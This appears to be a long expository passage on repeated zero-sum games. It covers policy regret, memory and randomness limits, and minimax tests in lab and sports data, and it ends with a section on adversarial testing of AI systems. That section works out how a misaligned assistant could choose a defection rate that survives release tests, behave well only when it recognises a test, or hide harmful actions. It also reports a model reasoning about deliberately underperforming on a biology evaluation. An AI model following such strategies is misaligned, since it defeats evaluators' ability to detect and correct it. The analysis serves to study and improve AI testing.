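Ordinary regret assumes that the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the player did. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) object to this assumption in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* and define policy regret, which compares a player's loss with what she would have lost by using one action throughout, given how the opponent would have reacted to it.

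In the main example, the adversary reacts only to the player's first action. If it is the one he has chosen to punish, she loses 1 in every later round, whatever she does. Otherwise she loses nothing. After a bad start, every action loses the same amount in each round, so her standard regret is zero. But a different first action would have prevented almost all her losses, so her policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. No algorithm can avoid this against every adversary, because the player cannot know beforehand which first action he will punish.

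An adversary in a fixed zero-sum game does not have this power, since the defender can return to minimax play at any time. Her policy regret can instead measure a missed opportunity. Suppose the intruder always tries the back if the guard watches it on the first night, and otherwise plays his 40–60 minimax strategy. A guard who starts at the front concedes about 36 entries in 100 nights, and her average regret is close to zero. Her policy regret is about 36, because she would have conceded almost none by always watching the back, but she has still conceded no more than the value of the game.

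Arora and colleagues propose a method for playing against adversaries who remember only the player's last few actions. The player divides the rounds into batches, repeats one action throughout each batch, and gives her learning algorithm only the average result. If the batches are longer than the adversary's memory, most of each average reflects how he responds when she plays that action steadily. Batching slows learning. If the original algorithm's regret grows as √n, the batched version's policy regret grows as n^(2/3), which over 10,000 rounds means 464 rather than 100, ignoring constants.

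In a zero-sum game, minimising policy regret can be dangerous. Suppose the guard keeps to one door for each batch of 20 nights, and the intruder always goes to the door she did not watch the night before, so he avoids her on all but the first night of a batch. She will learn to stay at the front, where she concedes 0.6 a night, because she would concede 0.9 at the back. Her policy regret per night is close to zero because no single door would do better against this intruder. But he nearly always goes to the back, so her ordinary regret is about 0.6 a night, and he gets far more than the value of the game. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret, and in this example it does not. A defender in a zero-sum game should keep her ordinary regret low and randomise afresh each round.

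### Learning with less information

Learning from past play usually requires some knowledge of the payoffs. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (Ablin and Cohen, 2025) studies a player who sees only her opponent's actions, while the opponent may know everything about the game. It builds on a copycat strategy that Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz introduced in 2010 for symmetric zero-sum games, in which swapping the players' actions swaps their payoffs.

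In such a game, her payoff when she plays rock against his scissors cancels her payoff when she plays scissors against his rock, whether rock or scissors wins. She therefore tries to make every pair of actions occur about as often in one order as in the other. Her expected total payoff then stays within a constant times √n of zero, the value of every symmetric zero-sum game. But she cannot win much either, even against a foolish opponent, because she doesn't know which of his actions are mistakes.

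Ablin and Cohen extend the strategy to symmetric games whose state changes with the players' actions, provided that the player using it knows how the state changes. If she doesn't, learning can be extremely slow. They cite a lower bound for games played in episodes of H rounds, under which regret over T episodes can be as large as the smaller of √(2^H × T) and T, up to a constant. For episodes of 20 rounds, the square root is smaller than T only after about a million episodes. Until then, a learner may make almost no progress.

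### Too little memory

A guard who makes a fresh random choice each night needs no memory, but memory matters if she has to prepare her choices in advance. Suppose a defender in matching pennies tosses a coin n times, writes down the results and repeats this schedule forever. An adversary who can remember n results will record the schedule during the first run and win every round after that.

Game theorists often represent limited memory by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The current state determines the player's action, and the opponent's action then moves the machine to its next state. The repeating schedule needs n states, one for each position. To remember any possible schedule of n coins, the adversary needs at least 2ⁿ states. Elchanan Ben-Porath showed in 1993 that in a long zero-sum game between automata, a player gains from a larger machine only if it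 is exponentially larger than the opponent's. Ehud Lehrer had found a similar threshold in 1988 for players who recall only a limited number of recent rounds.

A short calculation shows why a smaller advantage is not enough. Suppose the schedule has 1,000 coins and the adversary's machine has a million states. From any starting state, the machine wins each round of a run with probability 1/2 against a randomly chosen schedule. By a standard inequality, the chance that it wins at least 600 rounds of the run is at most e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. The chance that it wins that often from any of its million possible starting states is therefore at most 0.2 per cent. So for nearly every schedule, the adversary wins less than 60 per cent of the rounds in every run, however long the game lasts.

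This offers less protection than it seems to. A machine with a million states has about 20 bits of memory, while an adversary who can record 1,000 coin tosses has more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. The defender also has to store the schedule, and the number of states doesn't measure that storage. She can avoid this by not repeating herself, but then she needs new random choices.

A short memory need not hurt a defender who can randomise. In *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study security games, not necessarily zero-sum, in which the defender bases each choice only on the previous round. They consider strategies that fix a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the attacker does. Such a strategy can at best match the defender's Stackelberg payoff, but it is much faster to compute than the usual solution.

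### Too few random bits

Most people cannot produce a convincing random sequence in their heads, so a careful defender uses coins, dice or a computer. The randomness she needs grows with the length of the game. A fair coin toss supplies one bit, and the guard's 60–40 choice uses about 0.97 bits a night, or about 97 bits over 100 nights.

Suppose a defender in matching pennies has only b random bits for n rounds, and the adversary knows her strategy but not the bits. He can list every sequence she might play and cross off those that her past moves rule out. In each round, he prepares for the side of the coin she is more likely to play, given the remaining sequences. If both sides are equally likely, he loses half the time but learns a full bit from the result. If one is more likely, he learns less but is also less likely to lose. On average, he loses at most half a round for each bit he learns.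 Since there are only b bits to learn, his expected number of wins is at least n − b/2.

| Random bits for 100 rounds | Adversary's expected wins, at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50 |
| 50 | 75 |
| 10 | 95 |
| 0 | 100 |

This is prediction with a long memory. The adversary never gives up a round in order to influence a later one.

Marco Budinich and Lance Fortnow showed in 2011 that repeated matching pennies has no equilibrium, even an approximate one, if the players have far fewer random bits than rounds. In *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2018), Hubáček, Naor and Ullman extend this to every two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium requires randomness. As in Carmona's theorem, the players must play an equilibrium of the stage game in each round on the equilibrium path, which uses up some randomness every time. The paper also cites Abraham Neyman and Daijiro Okada's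 2000 result that an opponent with unlimited computing power can gain in proportion to the missing randomness.

Hubáček and colleagues show that games with common interests can need less randomness. If every player has a stage-game equilibrium that gives them more than their minimax payoff, a long repeated game can have an equilibrium in which the total number of random bits does not grow with the game's length. Players can follow a fixed pattern for most of the game because anyone who departed from it would lose the better payoffs at the end. Zero-sum games have no such better payoffs, so players cannot be deterred in this way.

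Many defenders can easily collect enough random bits, since ten thousand nights of 60–40 choices need about 1.2 kilobytes. A defender with only a short random seed can use a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches the seed into a long sequence that no efficient program can distinguish from real coin tosses.

The generator protects her only against adversaries with limited computing power. If she used a 128-bit seed for 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, an adversary who could check all 2¹²⁸ seeds would lose only 64 rounds on average. A realistic adversary cannot check them all but might find a shortcut. Pseudorandom generators exist only if one-way functions (which are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, and nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Hubáček and colleagues show that if they don't exist, an efficient adversary can learn to predict any defender whose supply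 of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and win more than the value of the game.

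## How people play in laboratories and professional sport

If two people play minimax in every round, each should succeed equally often with every action they use, and their choices should be independent of earlier rounds. Researchers have tested both predictions in card games played for small change, penalty kicks and hundreds of thousands of tennis serves.

### The two predictions

A player's success rates depend on the opponent's mixture. If a guard watches the front door 60 per cent of the time and the back door 40 per cent, an intruder gets in 36 per cent of the time at either door, even if he tries the front nine nights in ten. If he gets in 45 per cent of the time at the front and 30 per cent at the back, the guard must be watching each door half the time. Equal success rates for the intruder are therefore evidence that the guard mixes correctly, but they are weak evidence of how the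 intruder mixes.

The second prediction is that the order of the choices has no pattern an opponent can learn. A guard could watch the front on exactly 60 nights in a hundred and still follow such a pattern.

Neither failure proves that anyone is planning ahead. Unequal success rates usually suggest that the player should have used the better action more often, but they can also result from a good plan. One guard in the previous section tossed a coin after a night at the front and usually watched the back after a night at the back. The intruder's best plan against her was to alternate, which gave him a 0.30 chance of success on back-door nights and 0.72 on front-door nights. Someone who saw only these two rates would advise him to try the front every night, which would reduce his average chance from 0.51 to 0.45.

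Dependence between rounds also has several possible causes. People may switch too often when they try to be random, or they may be reacting to an opponent's habits. One action may change the next one's chance of success, as when a serve warms up the arm. A player may also be trying to influence what the opponent does later. To find out whether planning ahead helps, researchers have to compare the best choice for the current round with the best plan for the whole contest.

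### O'Neill's subjects

O'Neill had 25 pairs of subjects play his card game 105 times, always against the same opponent. The winner of each round received a nickel, so each pair shared $5.25. Minimax players would play the joker 40 per cent of the time. In Walker and Wooders's tabulation, subjects in role A played it 36 per cent of the time on average, and those in role B 43 per cent.

Individuals were much further from the prediction. A minimax player would lay about 42 jokers in 105 rounds, with a standard deviation of 5, but the subjects' totals ranged from 17 to 76. The subject who laid 76 was in role B, and A wins whenever both players lay a joker. If B had not reacted, A could therefore have won 72 per cent of the rounds by laying a joker every time. A laid only 35 jokers and won 42 per cent.

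Walker and Wooders tested whether each subject won equally often with jokers and with number cards. They found a significant difference at the 5 per cent level for ten of the 50 subjects, when chance alone would produce two or three. If all the subjects had been playing minimax, the probability of differences this large across the whole group would have been about 1 in 10¹⁴.

Subjects did not play their cards in random order either. Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, found strong serial correlation, meaning that subjects' choices depended on their own earlier ones. Several subjects also responded to their opponents' past moves. Brown and Rosenthal interpret this as evidence that the players did not expect their opponents to play minimax. They found no sign that play came closer to minimax with experience.

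Most of the subjects whose sequences failed Walker and Wooders's test of independence switched between jokers and number cards too often. For example, one subject in role B laid 52 jokers and 53 number cards, but switched 78 times out of a possible 104. An opponent who noticed could have laid a number card after each of B's jokers and a joker after each of B's number cards. If B chose evenly among the number cards, this would have won about 50 per cent of the rounds after a joker and 75 per cent of the others, for an average of 62 per cent. That is far above the game's value to A, which is 40 per cent. The opponent would have needed to remember only the previous round, and would not have had to sacrifice anything in one round to gain in a later one.

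Shachat (2002), in *Mixed Strategy Play and the Minimax Hypothesis*, concluded that subjects in O'Neill's game did not even intend to play minimax. He elicited their mixtures directly to test whether people depart from minimax only because they cannot produce a random sequence. Discussion may help. Okano compared individuals with two-person teams who could talk freely before choosing, and the teams' play was consistent with minimax.

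The subjects also had little to lose by playing badly. If B plays the joker half the time, A can win 50 per cent of the rounds instead of 40. If A notices, this costs B half a cent per round, or about 52 cents over the whole session. It costs B nothing if A plays minimax.

### Attitudes to risk and lottery tickets

Many experiments use games with several possible payments. If subjects in these games do not play the predicted mixture, the reason may be that the experimenter misjudged their attitudes to risk. O'Neill's two-outcome design rules out this explanation for a single round, and Wooders and Shachat's theorem rules it out for the whole session, provided that subjects always prefer an extra win. Subjects who are bored or feel sorry for their opponent might not always prefer one.

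For games with more outcomes, experimenters have tried to make subjects risk-neutral by paying them in lottery tickets. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf used this method in bargaining experiments in 1979. Suppose each ticket adds one percentage point to a subject's chance of winning 20 dollars. Fifty tickets for certain give a 50 per cent chance of the prize, and so does a coin toss between no tickets and a hundred. A subject who maximises expected utility should be indifferent between them, whatever the shape of their utility curve. If paid in money, the same subject might strongly prefer one option. For example, if utility is the square root of the payment, 10 dollars for certain has a utility of 3.16, but a coin toss between nothing and 20 dollars has an expected utility of 2.24.

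Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink tested this method in 1999. They gave subjects choices between lotteries and asked them to value lotteries, paying one group in tickets and another in money. The group paid in tickets departed further from risk neutrality. The method assumes that people combine the two stages of chance correctly and care only about the final probability of winning, but many people do not.

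A two-outcome game requires only that subjects prefer a higher chance of winning to a lower one. O'Neill's results are therefore harder to dismiss than those of an experiment that relies on lottery tickets to control attitudes to risk.

### Ten tennis matches

Professional athletes have years of practice and play for much higher stakes than laboratory subjects. To see whether this brings them closer to minimax, Walker and Wooders watched recordings of ten tennis matches between top male players, played from 1974 to 1997. Each match contained four point games, making 40. They recorded the direction of each first serve and who won the point. They could not see which direction the receiver expected, so they could not calculate the minimax mixtures, but they could check whether the server won equally often serving in either direction.

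The servers won 64 per cent of points when they served to the left and 65 per cent when they served to the right. Walker and Wooders found a significant difference between the two win rates, at the 5 per cent level, in only one of the 40 point games, while chance alone would produce two on average. Across all 40 games together, minimax play would produce larger differences than these about 85 per cent of the time.

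The servers were less successful at being unpredictable. As a group, they changed direction too often for their serves to be independent, though less so than O'Neill's subjects. The serves failed the test for independence in five of the 40 point games, compared with 15 of O'Neill's 50 subjects.

The strength of the evidence from equal success rates depends on the power of the test, which is the probability that it detects a departure of a given size. In Walker and Wooders's example of a point game, the receiver should expect a serve to the left two-thirds of the time. If every receiver expected this only half the time, servers would win 68.5 per cent of points when serving left and 61 per cent when serving right. The test on all 40 point games would detect this difference with probability 0.58.

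A server who noticed a departure of this size could serve left every time and win 68.5 per cent of points instead of 65, until the receiver adjusted. If points are independent, this would raise the server's chance of winning a service game from 83 to 88 per cent. Even if every receiver made this mistake, the test would fail to detect it more than four times in ten.

An individual point game provides even less information. Serving from one side of the court in the 1982 Wimbledon final, Jimmy Connors won 50 per cent of points when he served left and 70 per cent when he served right, but even this difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) notes that the success rates for left and right serves differed by at least five percentage points in 29 of the 40 point games.

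### Penalty kicks

A penalty kick in football is also close to a two-outcome game, and the kicker and goalkeeper choose a side at almost the same time. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found that football players, unlike the tennis players, passed both tests: they succeeded equally often with each choice, and their choices were independent of earlier ones.

His data contained 1,417 kicks, from which he studied 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each taken part in at least 30. Only two of the kickers had significantly different scoring rates on the two sides. But a test on 30 kicks can easily miss a real difference. If a kicker takes 15 kicks to each side and scores 90 per cent of the time on one and 70 per cent on the other, a test at the 5 per cent level would detect the difference less than a third of the time.

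Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2016) also point out in *Nash at Wimbledon* that Palacios-Huerta's analysis ignores changes of opponent. A kicker usually faces a different goalkeeper each time, and the correct mixture may depend on the goalkeeper. Penalties are also often weeks apart, so they are a poor test of how two opponents adapt to each other over many rounds in quick succession.

Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij later reported that professional footballers also play minimax in abstract laboratory games. Gauriot and colleagues note that Levitt, List and Reiley could not reproduce this result, and that Wooders found the original data inconsistent with minimax. Skill at one game may therefore not carry over to another.

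### Half a million serves

To obtain a more powerful test, Gauriot and colleagues used nearly 500,000 serves from 3,172 professional matches between 2005 and 2009, recorded by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball. Most matches contributed few serves of each kind, and Walker and Wooders's test can produce false differences when many small samples are combined, so Gauriot and colleagues developed a new one. The new test includes a random element, so they ran it many times and reported how often it showed a difference at the 5 per cent level.

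| Data | Share of runs that found unequal success rates |
|---|---|
| Men's first serves | 0% |
| Women's first serves | 44.9% |
| Women's second serves | 16.0% |
| O'Neill's subjects | 100% |

O'Neill's data contain only 5,250 choices, while the women's data contain more than 150,000 serves. The women were thus much closer to minimax than the students, although the test sometimes found a difference.

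Among women, servers' success rates were consistent with minimax when the receiver ranked above the median, but clearly inconsistent with it when she ranked below. One would expect this if better players mix more accurately, because the receiver's mixture determines the server's success rates.

Both men and women changed serve direction too often, women more than men. Higher-ranked men did so less than lower-ranked men, but rank made no significant difference among women. Gauriot and colleagues conjecture that this is because the serve matters more in the men's game, so a man who mixes badly loses more points and is less likely to reach the top. The average first serve was 160 kilometres per hour for men and 135 for women, and men won a larger share of the points they served.

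### Baseball and American football

Kenneth Kovash and Steven Levitt criticised the earlier sports studies for their low statistical power. In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* (2009), they examined more than three million baseball pitches and about 125,000 American football plays. They concluded that pitchers threw too many fastballs, that football teams passed too rarely, and that both switched between choices too often. They estimated that correcting these errors could win a baseball team up to two extra games a season and a football team more than half a game.

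Baseball and American football provide more data than tennis but fit the theory less well. A pitch can have many results, such as a strike, a ball, a single or a home run, and a football play can gain or lose any number of yards. To compare two choices, a researcher has to decide what each result is worth, which may depend on the score and the time left. A team that needs a few safe yards may rightly choose a play with a lower average gain.

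Anderson and colleagues cite other researchers who found errors in these sports. David Romer found that football teams often made the wrong decision on fourth down, their last chance to keep the ball. Vivek Bhattacharya and Greg Howard found that some types of pitch were significantly more successful than others.

### Modelling the whole service game

Anderson and colleagues dispute the result for the best tennis players too. They used data from the Match Charting Project, whose volunteers record professional matches serve by serve. They downloaded records of 3,587 matches and 548,302 serves, but their main analysis covers ten pairings of six former world number ones on hard courts, counting Federer serving to Nadal separately from Nadal serving to Federer. Unlike Walker and Wooders, they include serves aimed at the receiver's body.

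For each pairing, they estimate the chance that a serve in each direction lands in and the chance that the server then wins the rally. These chances can depend on the side of the court, whether it is a first or second serve, and the directions of the last two first serves. Combining these factors with the score gives 298 possible states. They can then calculate the server's chance of winning the service game under any plan, much as we did for the best-of-three match.

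In equilibrium, every direction a server uses in a given state must give the same chance of winning the game. If servers use all three directions in every state, every plan must do equally well, even one that always serves left. Anderson and colleagues found that the chance of winning the point differed between directions in nine of the ten pairings. A more cautious test, which compared the chances of winning the game at only a few scores, found differences in six.

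Much of the disagreement with earlier studies comes from how they group the serves. When Anderson and colleagues ignored the directions of earlier serves, they found unequal chances of winning the point in only two pairings. Walker and Wooders show how this can happen with an example of a point game in which the receiver expects a repeat too often, giving left a probability of 0.87 after a serve to the left but only 0.47 after a serve to the right.

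| | After a serve to the left | After a serve to the right | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's chance when serving left | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Server's chance when serving right | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

If the server uses each direction equally often in both situations, the overall success rates are equal. But a server who always switched direction would win almost 70 per cent of points instead of 65. So equal success rates over a whole match do not show that either player is choosing well at each point.

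### What better serving would gain

Anderson and colleagues next calculate how much each server could gain if the receiver did not react. They compare the server's actual play with two plans. In the first, the server chooses the best serve for the current point, allowing for a possible second serve. In the second, the server chooses the best serve for the whole service game, and so may accept a worse serve now to improve later ones. The table gives the estimated chance of winning a service game for four pairings and the average for all ten.

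| Server and receiver | Actual play | Best for each point | Best for the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 0.712 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 0.848 | 0.927 | 0.937 |
| Federer to Djokovic | 0.818 | 0.870 | 0.877 |
| Murray to Djokovic | 0.717 | 0.860 | 0.869 |
| Average of ten pairings | 0.803 | 0.900 | 0.904 |

The improvements are large partly because the scoring system magnifies small advantages. If points are independent, a player who goes from winning 50 per cent of points to 55 per cent goes from winning 50 per cent of games to 62.3 per cent.

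Almost all of the gain comes from choosing a better serve for the current point. Planning for the rest of the game adds at most one percentage point, and in five of the ten pairings it adds nothing measurable. These results are evidence against minimax as a description of how professionals play, but they suggest that a server loses very little by thinking only about the current point.

The players do not seem to look further ahead either. Anderson and colleagues fitted three models, in which the server tries to win the current serve, the current point or the whole game. The whole-game model fitted best in only one pairing. It could explain the servers' choices as good planning only by assuming that they were far too pessimistic. For example, it implied that Nadal would win 64 per cent of his service games against Federer, when he actually won 79 per cent. Anderson and colleagues conclude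 that the players' main problem is mistaken beliefs about which serves work, not a failure to plan.

An extended analysis covered 99 combinations of server, receiver and surface, including women and lower-ranked players. The best plan raised the chance of winning a service game by an average of 26 per cent of its original level. Servers who were already winning most of their games had less to gain.

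### Does one serve affect the next?

Planning ahead helps a tennis server only if one serve changes the chances of success on later serves. In nine of the ten pairings, the direction of a first serve depended on the direction of the last first serve from the same side. But the chances of landing the serve and winning the rally depended on that earlier direction in only two pairings, where the effect was barely significant at the 5 per cent level.

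Anderson and colleagues suggest that if repeating a serve makes it more accurate, the receiver may cancel that advantage by preparing for a repeat. Servers' choices would then depend on earlier serves even in equilibrium. This undermines the usual conclusion that switching too often is a mistake, but it does not show that the switching is optimal, since poor randomisation would produce the same pattern.

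Points in tennis also appear to affect each other only slightly. In a study cited by Anderson and colleagues, Franc Klaassen and Jan Magnus analysed nearly 90,000 points at Wimbledon. They found that treating points as independent, with a constant chance of winning, was not quite accurate but was often a good approximation.

### How reliable are the estimated gains?

The calculations assume that the receiver keeps playing as before. Anderson and colleagues do not recommend the best plans to players because they are pure strategies, which a receiver would eventually notice. They also calculate mixed strategies that would be harder to detect and still improve on actual play, but only a trial in real matches could show how long the gains would last.

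Sampling error may also make the gains look too large. Suppose a server's true chance of winning a point is 65 per cent in all three directions, and we estimate each rate from 100 serves. On average, the highest of the three estimates will be about 69 per cent. A server who switched to that direction would seem to raise the chance of winning a game from 83 to 89 per cent, although the true gain is zero. The samples here are not much larger. The estimates for Nadal serving to Djokovic use 1,405 serves, or about 117 for each combination of direction, side of the court, and first or second serve.

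Anderson and colleagues check their results by generating 500 random variations of the estimated chances and comparing the plans on each. The best plan still does better than actual play. However, the variations centre on the same estimates that made the chosen directions look good, so the check does not remove the problem. Calculating the plan from half of the matches and testing it on the other half would be better. The evidence that success rates differ is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the gains. The same problem should, if anything, exaggerate the benefit of planning ahead, so the finding that this benefit is small is more secure.

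A server may also know things that are not in the data, such as that his shoulder hurts. Anderson and colleagues reply that their plans use only public information and still do better on average. They also find no sign that the chances of success in a given situation changed over the years, though the servers' choices did. If a pairing has only one equilibrium, this is further evidence that the players were not playing it, and they may still have been experimenting.

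### Saving the best serve

Anderson and colleagues' model resets at the start of each service game, so it cannot represent a serve that loses its effect over the match as the receiver gets used to it. Such a serve would resemble Axelrod's surprise. The match theorem would no longer apply, and a player would have reason to save the serve for important points.

*Minimax Under Pressure* looks for this pattern among ten of the best male servers from 2010 to 2015. It separates ordinary points from pressure points, which include deuce, tie-breaks and break points (when the server is one point from losing the game). Minimax play requires equal success rates for all serve directions and the same mix of directions at both kinds of point. The paper rejects this combined prediction at the 1 per cent level for the ten players together and at the 5 per cent level for six of them individually. When the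 two kinds of point are pooled, the results for most players are consistent with minimax.

Eight of the ten tended to use their more successful serves more often under pressure, and servers almost stopped aiming at the body. For example, when John Isner served from the left side of the court on ordinary points, he won 72 per cent with wide serves and 65 per cent with serves down the middle, but he served wide only 38 per cent of the time. On pressure points he served wide more often than down the middle. His success rates alone are weak evidence, because with about 420 serves the difference between them is only about 1.5 standard errors.

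Isner may have been right to save his wide serve if receivers would otherwise have got used to it. But saving a serve can make a player predictable. In the 1980 Wimbledon final, John McEnroe served down the middle from the left side about half the time overall, but only 20 per cent of the time at 30–40. In the fourth-set tie-break, he served almost every point from that side to Björn Borg's backhand. By the end of the tie-break, Borg was moving to his backhand before McEnroe served, and Borg went on to win the match.

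The paper combines matches against different opponents, which could produce a similar pattern even if no one saved a serve. Suppose a server goes wide on 30 per cent of points against weak receivers and 60 per cent against strong ones, whatever the score. He plays the same number of points against each group, but pressure points make up 20 per cent of those against weak receivers and 40 per cent of those against strong ones. He will then serve wide on 50 per cent of pressure points and 43 per cent of the others. To avoid this, the paper uses opponents with similar rankings and playing styles. Comparing points within a single match would be more reliable, but one match rarely contains enough pressure points. A direct test would also have to show that a serve becomes less effective the more often a player uses it.

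## Repeated adversarial testing of AI systems

Developers of AI systems try to find failures before users or attackers do. In red teaming, a tester looks for requests that make a system behave harmfully, and the developer fixes the failures the tester finds. In a release test, the developer gives the system a set of tasks and releases it only if it behaves well. Either process becomes iterated adversarial testing when it is repeated over many rounds, with one side looking for failures and the other fixing the system or deciding whether to release it.

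The adversary that plans across these rounds may be an outside tester. It may also be the tested system, if it behaves well during tests and misbehaves after release.

### A tester who plans ahead

A round of red teaming rarely has only two outcomes, because harmful answers vary in seriousness and a system can also fail by refusing a harmless request. The tester usually knows of weaknesses that the developer does not, and a developer who repairs only the latest failure is predictable, like a guard who always watches the door used the night before. Even without these complications, the developer's repairs can make it worthwhile for the tester to plan across rounds.

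Suppose a tester has two rounds and knows of two faults. An attempt on the broad fault succeeds with probability 0.9, and an attempt on the narrow one with probability 0.6. After a successful attempt, the developer repairs the fault, and repairing the broad fault also removes the narrow one, but not the reverse. A tester who considers each round separately tries the broad fault first and tries it again if the first attempt fails, averaging 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 successes. A tester who starts with the narrow fault and keeps the broad one for the second round averages 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5.

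Each round here has two outcomes, and the tester always wants another success. Wooders and Shachat's theorem does not apply because the tester's choice in the first round affects which game the players face in the second. The rounds form a stochastic game of the kind Shapley studied.

The developer would rather learn about the broad fault first. If the tester works for the developer, their interests conflict only because the developer pays per success. A bonus worth 0.6 of a success for exposing the broad fault in the first round would remove the tester's reason to wait. A real attacker would not accept such a bonus and may save a serious fault until the stakes are high, as in Axelrod and Iliev's model.

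### The evaluation game

When the system is the adversary, it may have an incentive to "lose" early rounds by behaving well, because misbehaving in a test could prevent its release. This violates preference monotonicity. The system may also have private information about its aims and whether it is being tested.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, illustrate the problem with a coding assistant. A company gives it 1,000 tests, and after release it will handle 10,000 real tasks. On each task the assistant either writes secure code (complies) or writes code with a security flaw (defects). The company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it prefers to defect in real use. An aligned assistant always complies. The company releases the assistant only if it sees no defection in the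 tests. The argument assumes only that the assistant acts as if it were pursuing a payoff, not that it has desires.

If a misaligned assistant defected on 1 per cent of tasks regardless of the tests, it would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A clean record would then be nearly conclusive evidence against such misalignment. But a strategic assistant would take the tests into account when choosing how often to defect.

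Suppose that tests and real tasks look alike and that the assistant does not remember earlier tasks. It can then choose only a single probability p of defecting, which applies to every task. A defection in real use is worth 1 to it, a compliant use is worth c, and staying unreleased is worth nothing. Its expected payoff is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × [p + (1 − p) × c] × 10,000.

The first factor is the chance of passing. The table shows what happens when c is zero.

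| Rate of defection | Chance of passing | Defections after release | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.05% | 61% | 5 | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.2% | 14% | 20 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |

A misaligned assistant does best by defecting at a rate of 1/1,001. It then passes with a probability of about 37 per cent and goes on to defect about ten times. A clean record lowers the company's estimate of the probability of misalignment only from 50 to 27 per cent.

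Doubling the number of tests to 2,000 would halve the assistant's best defection rate and the number of defections after release. The chance of passing would stay at about 37 per cent, because the assistant would be less likely to defect in each test. The number of real tasks doesn't affect the best rate, so with 1,000 tests and ten million real tasks, the assistant would defect about 10,000 times.

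### When compliant use has some value

The result changes if the assistant gains even a little from compliant use. An assistant that never defects is certain to pass and earns c on every real task. Suppose it instead defects with a tiny probability ε on each task. It gains ε × (1 − c) per real task, because a defection is worth 1 instead of c. But it now fails the tests with a probability of about 1,000ε, which costs it c per real task. Defecting therefore pays only if

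1 − c > 1,000c, or c < 1/1,001.

The payoff has a single peak as p varies, so if a tiny rate of defection does not pay, a larger one does not either. Kovařík and colleagues' general formula for the best rate is

p = 1 − [1/(1 − c)] × 1,000/1,001,

which falls to zero at c = 1/1,001. Above that point the assistant never defects, in tests or in use. The company learns nothing about its aims from a clean record and still thinks misalignment has a probability of 50 per cent. The tests work as a deterrent even though they detect nothing.

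This is possible because the game is not zero-sum. If c is positive, the company and the misaligned assistant both prefer a compliant release to no release. If their interests were strictly opposed, the assistant would prefer no release to the compliant release the company wanted, so c would be negative. At c = −0.01, the assistant's best rate of defection rises to about 1.1 per cent, and it passes only about twice in 100,000 attempts. A worst-case model that treated the two sides as pure opponents would therefore make the tests look much better at catching misaligned systems than they are.

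### When tests and use look different

If the assistant can always recognise a test, it complies 1,000 times and then defects 10,000 times. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used this strategy, detecting an emissions test and switching to a low-emission mode until the test ended.

An assistant also benefits from recognising only some of the tests. Suppose 99 per cent of tests contain a clear sign that they are tests, and real tasks never do. The assistant can comply whenever it sees the sign, which leaves about ten tests that might be real. Its best plan is to defect on about a tenth of the tasks without a sign. It still passes with a probability of about 37 per cent, but it defects about 1,000 times after release instead of ten. The roughly 990 recognisable tests have no effect on this result. Adding more tests would still help the testers, because one in a hundred of them would look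 real.

Now suppose that in 5 per cent of real tasks the assistant sees something that could not occur in a test, and that it has no other way to tell tests from real use. It can defect only in those tasks and comply in all others. It would then pass every test and later defect about 500 times. Even a million tests would not expose it, because it never defects in a test.

A misaligned assistant might also risk defecting on some of the uninformative tasks. By the same reasoning as before, with 1,000 tests this is worthwhile only if fewer than one real task in 1,001 reveals itself. Adding tests lowers this threshold, which makes waiting more attractive. If one real task in 2,000 reveals itself, an assistant facing 1,000 tests takes some risks and fails with a probability of 39 per cent. With 2,000 tests, it waits for proof that a task is real and never fails, although it then defects about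 five times after release instead of ten.

HP printers, for example, accepted other manufacturers' ink cartridges during testing but began to reject them after a firmware update. The change was set to take effect several months after the update, so a tester could have run any number of trials in the meantime without discovering it.

People programmed the cars and printers to behave this way, but Kovařík and colleagues also describe a case where nobody did. Researchers breeding digital organisms wanted to eliminate those that replicated quickly, so they measured replication rates in particular test episodes. Selection, without any planning, produced organisms that replicated quickly except in those episodes.

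### Harm that the tests miss

The evaluation game also assumes that the company notices every defection. Suppose the assistant has a third option that looks exactly like compliance but slightly serves its own aims, with a value of v per real task. The assistant will then never truly comply, and if v is at least 1/1,001, it will choose the hidden option every time. With v = 0.01, it passes every test and gains as much over 10,000 real tasks as from 100 open defections. Further tests of the same kind cannot reduce this harm. Kovařík and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from the simple model that enough tests can make the expected harm arbitrarily small.

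Some tests also give a strategic system a reason to underperform, because a developer may restrict a system that proves too capable in a dangerous field. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 in a test whose documentation said that a high biology score would prevent the model's release. The model first planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that this might be a test of its ethics and submitted the correct ones.

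### How often models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. Each model read a record and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The record's score was the share of answers pointing to a test.

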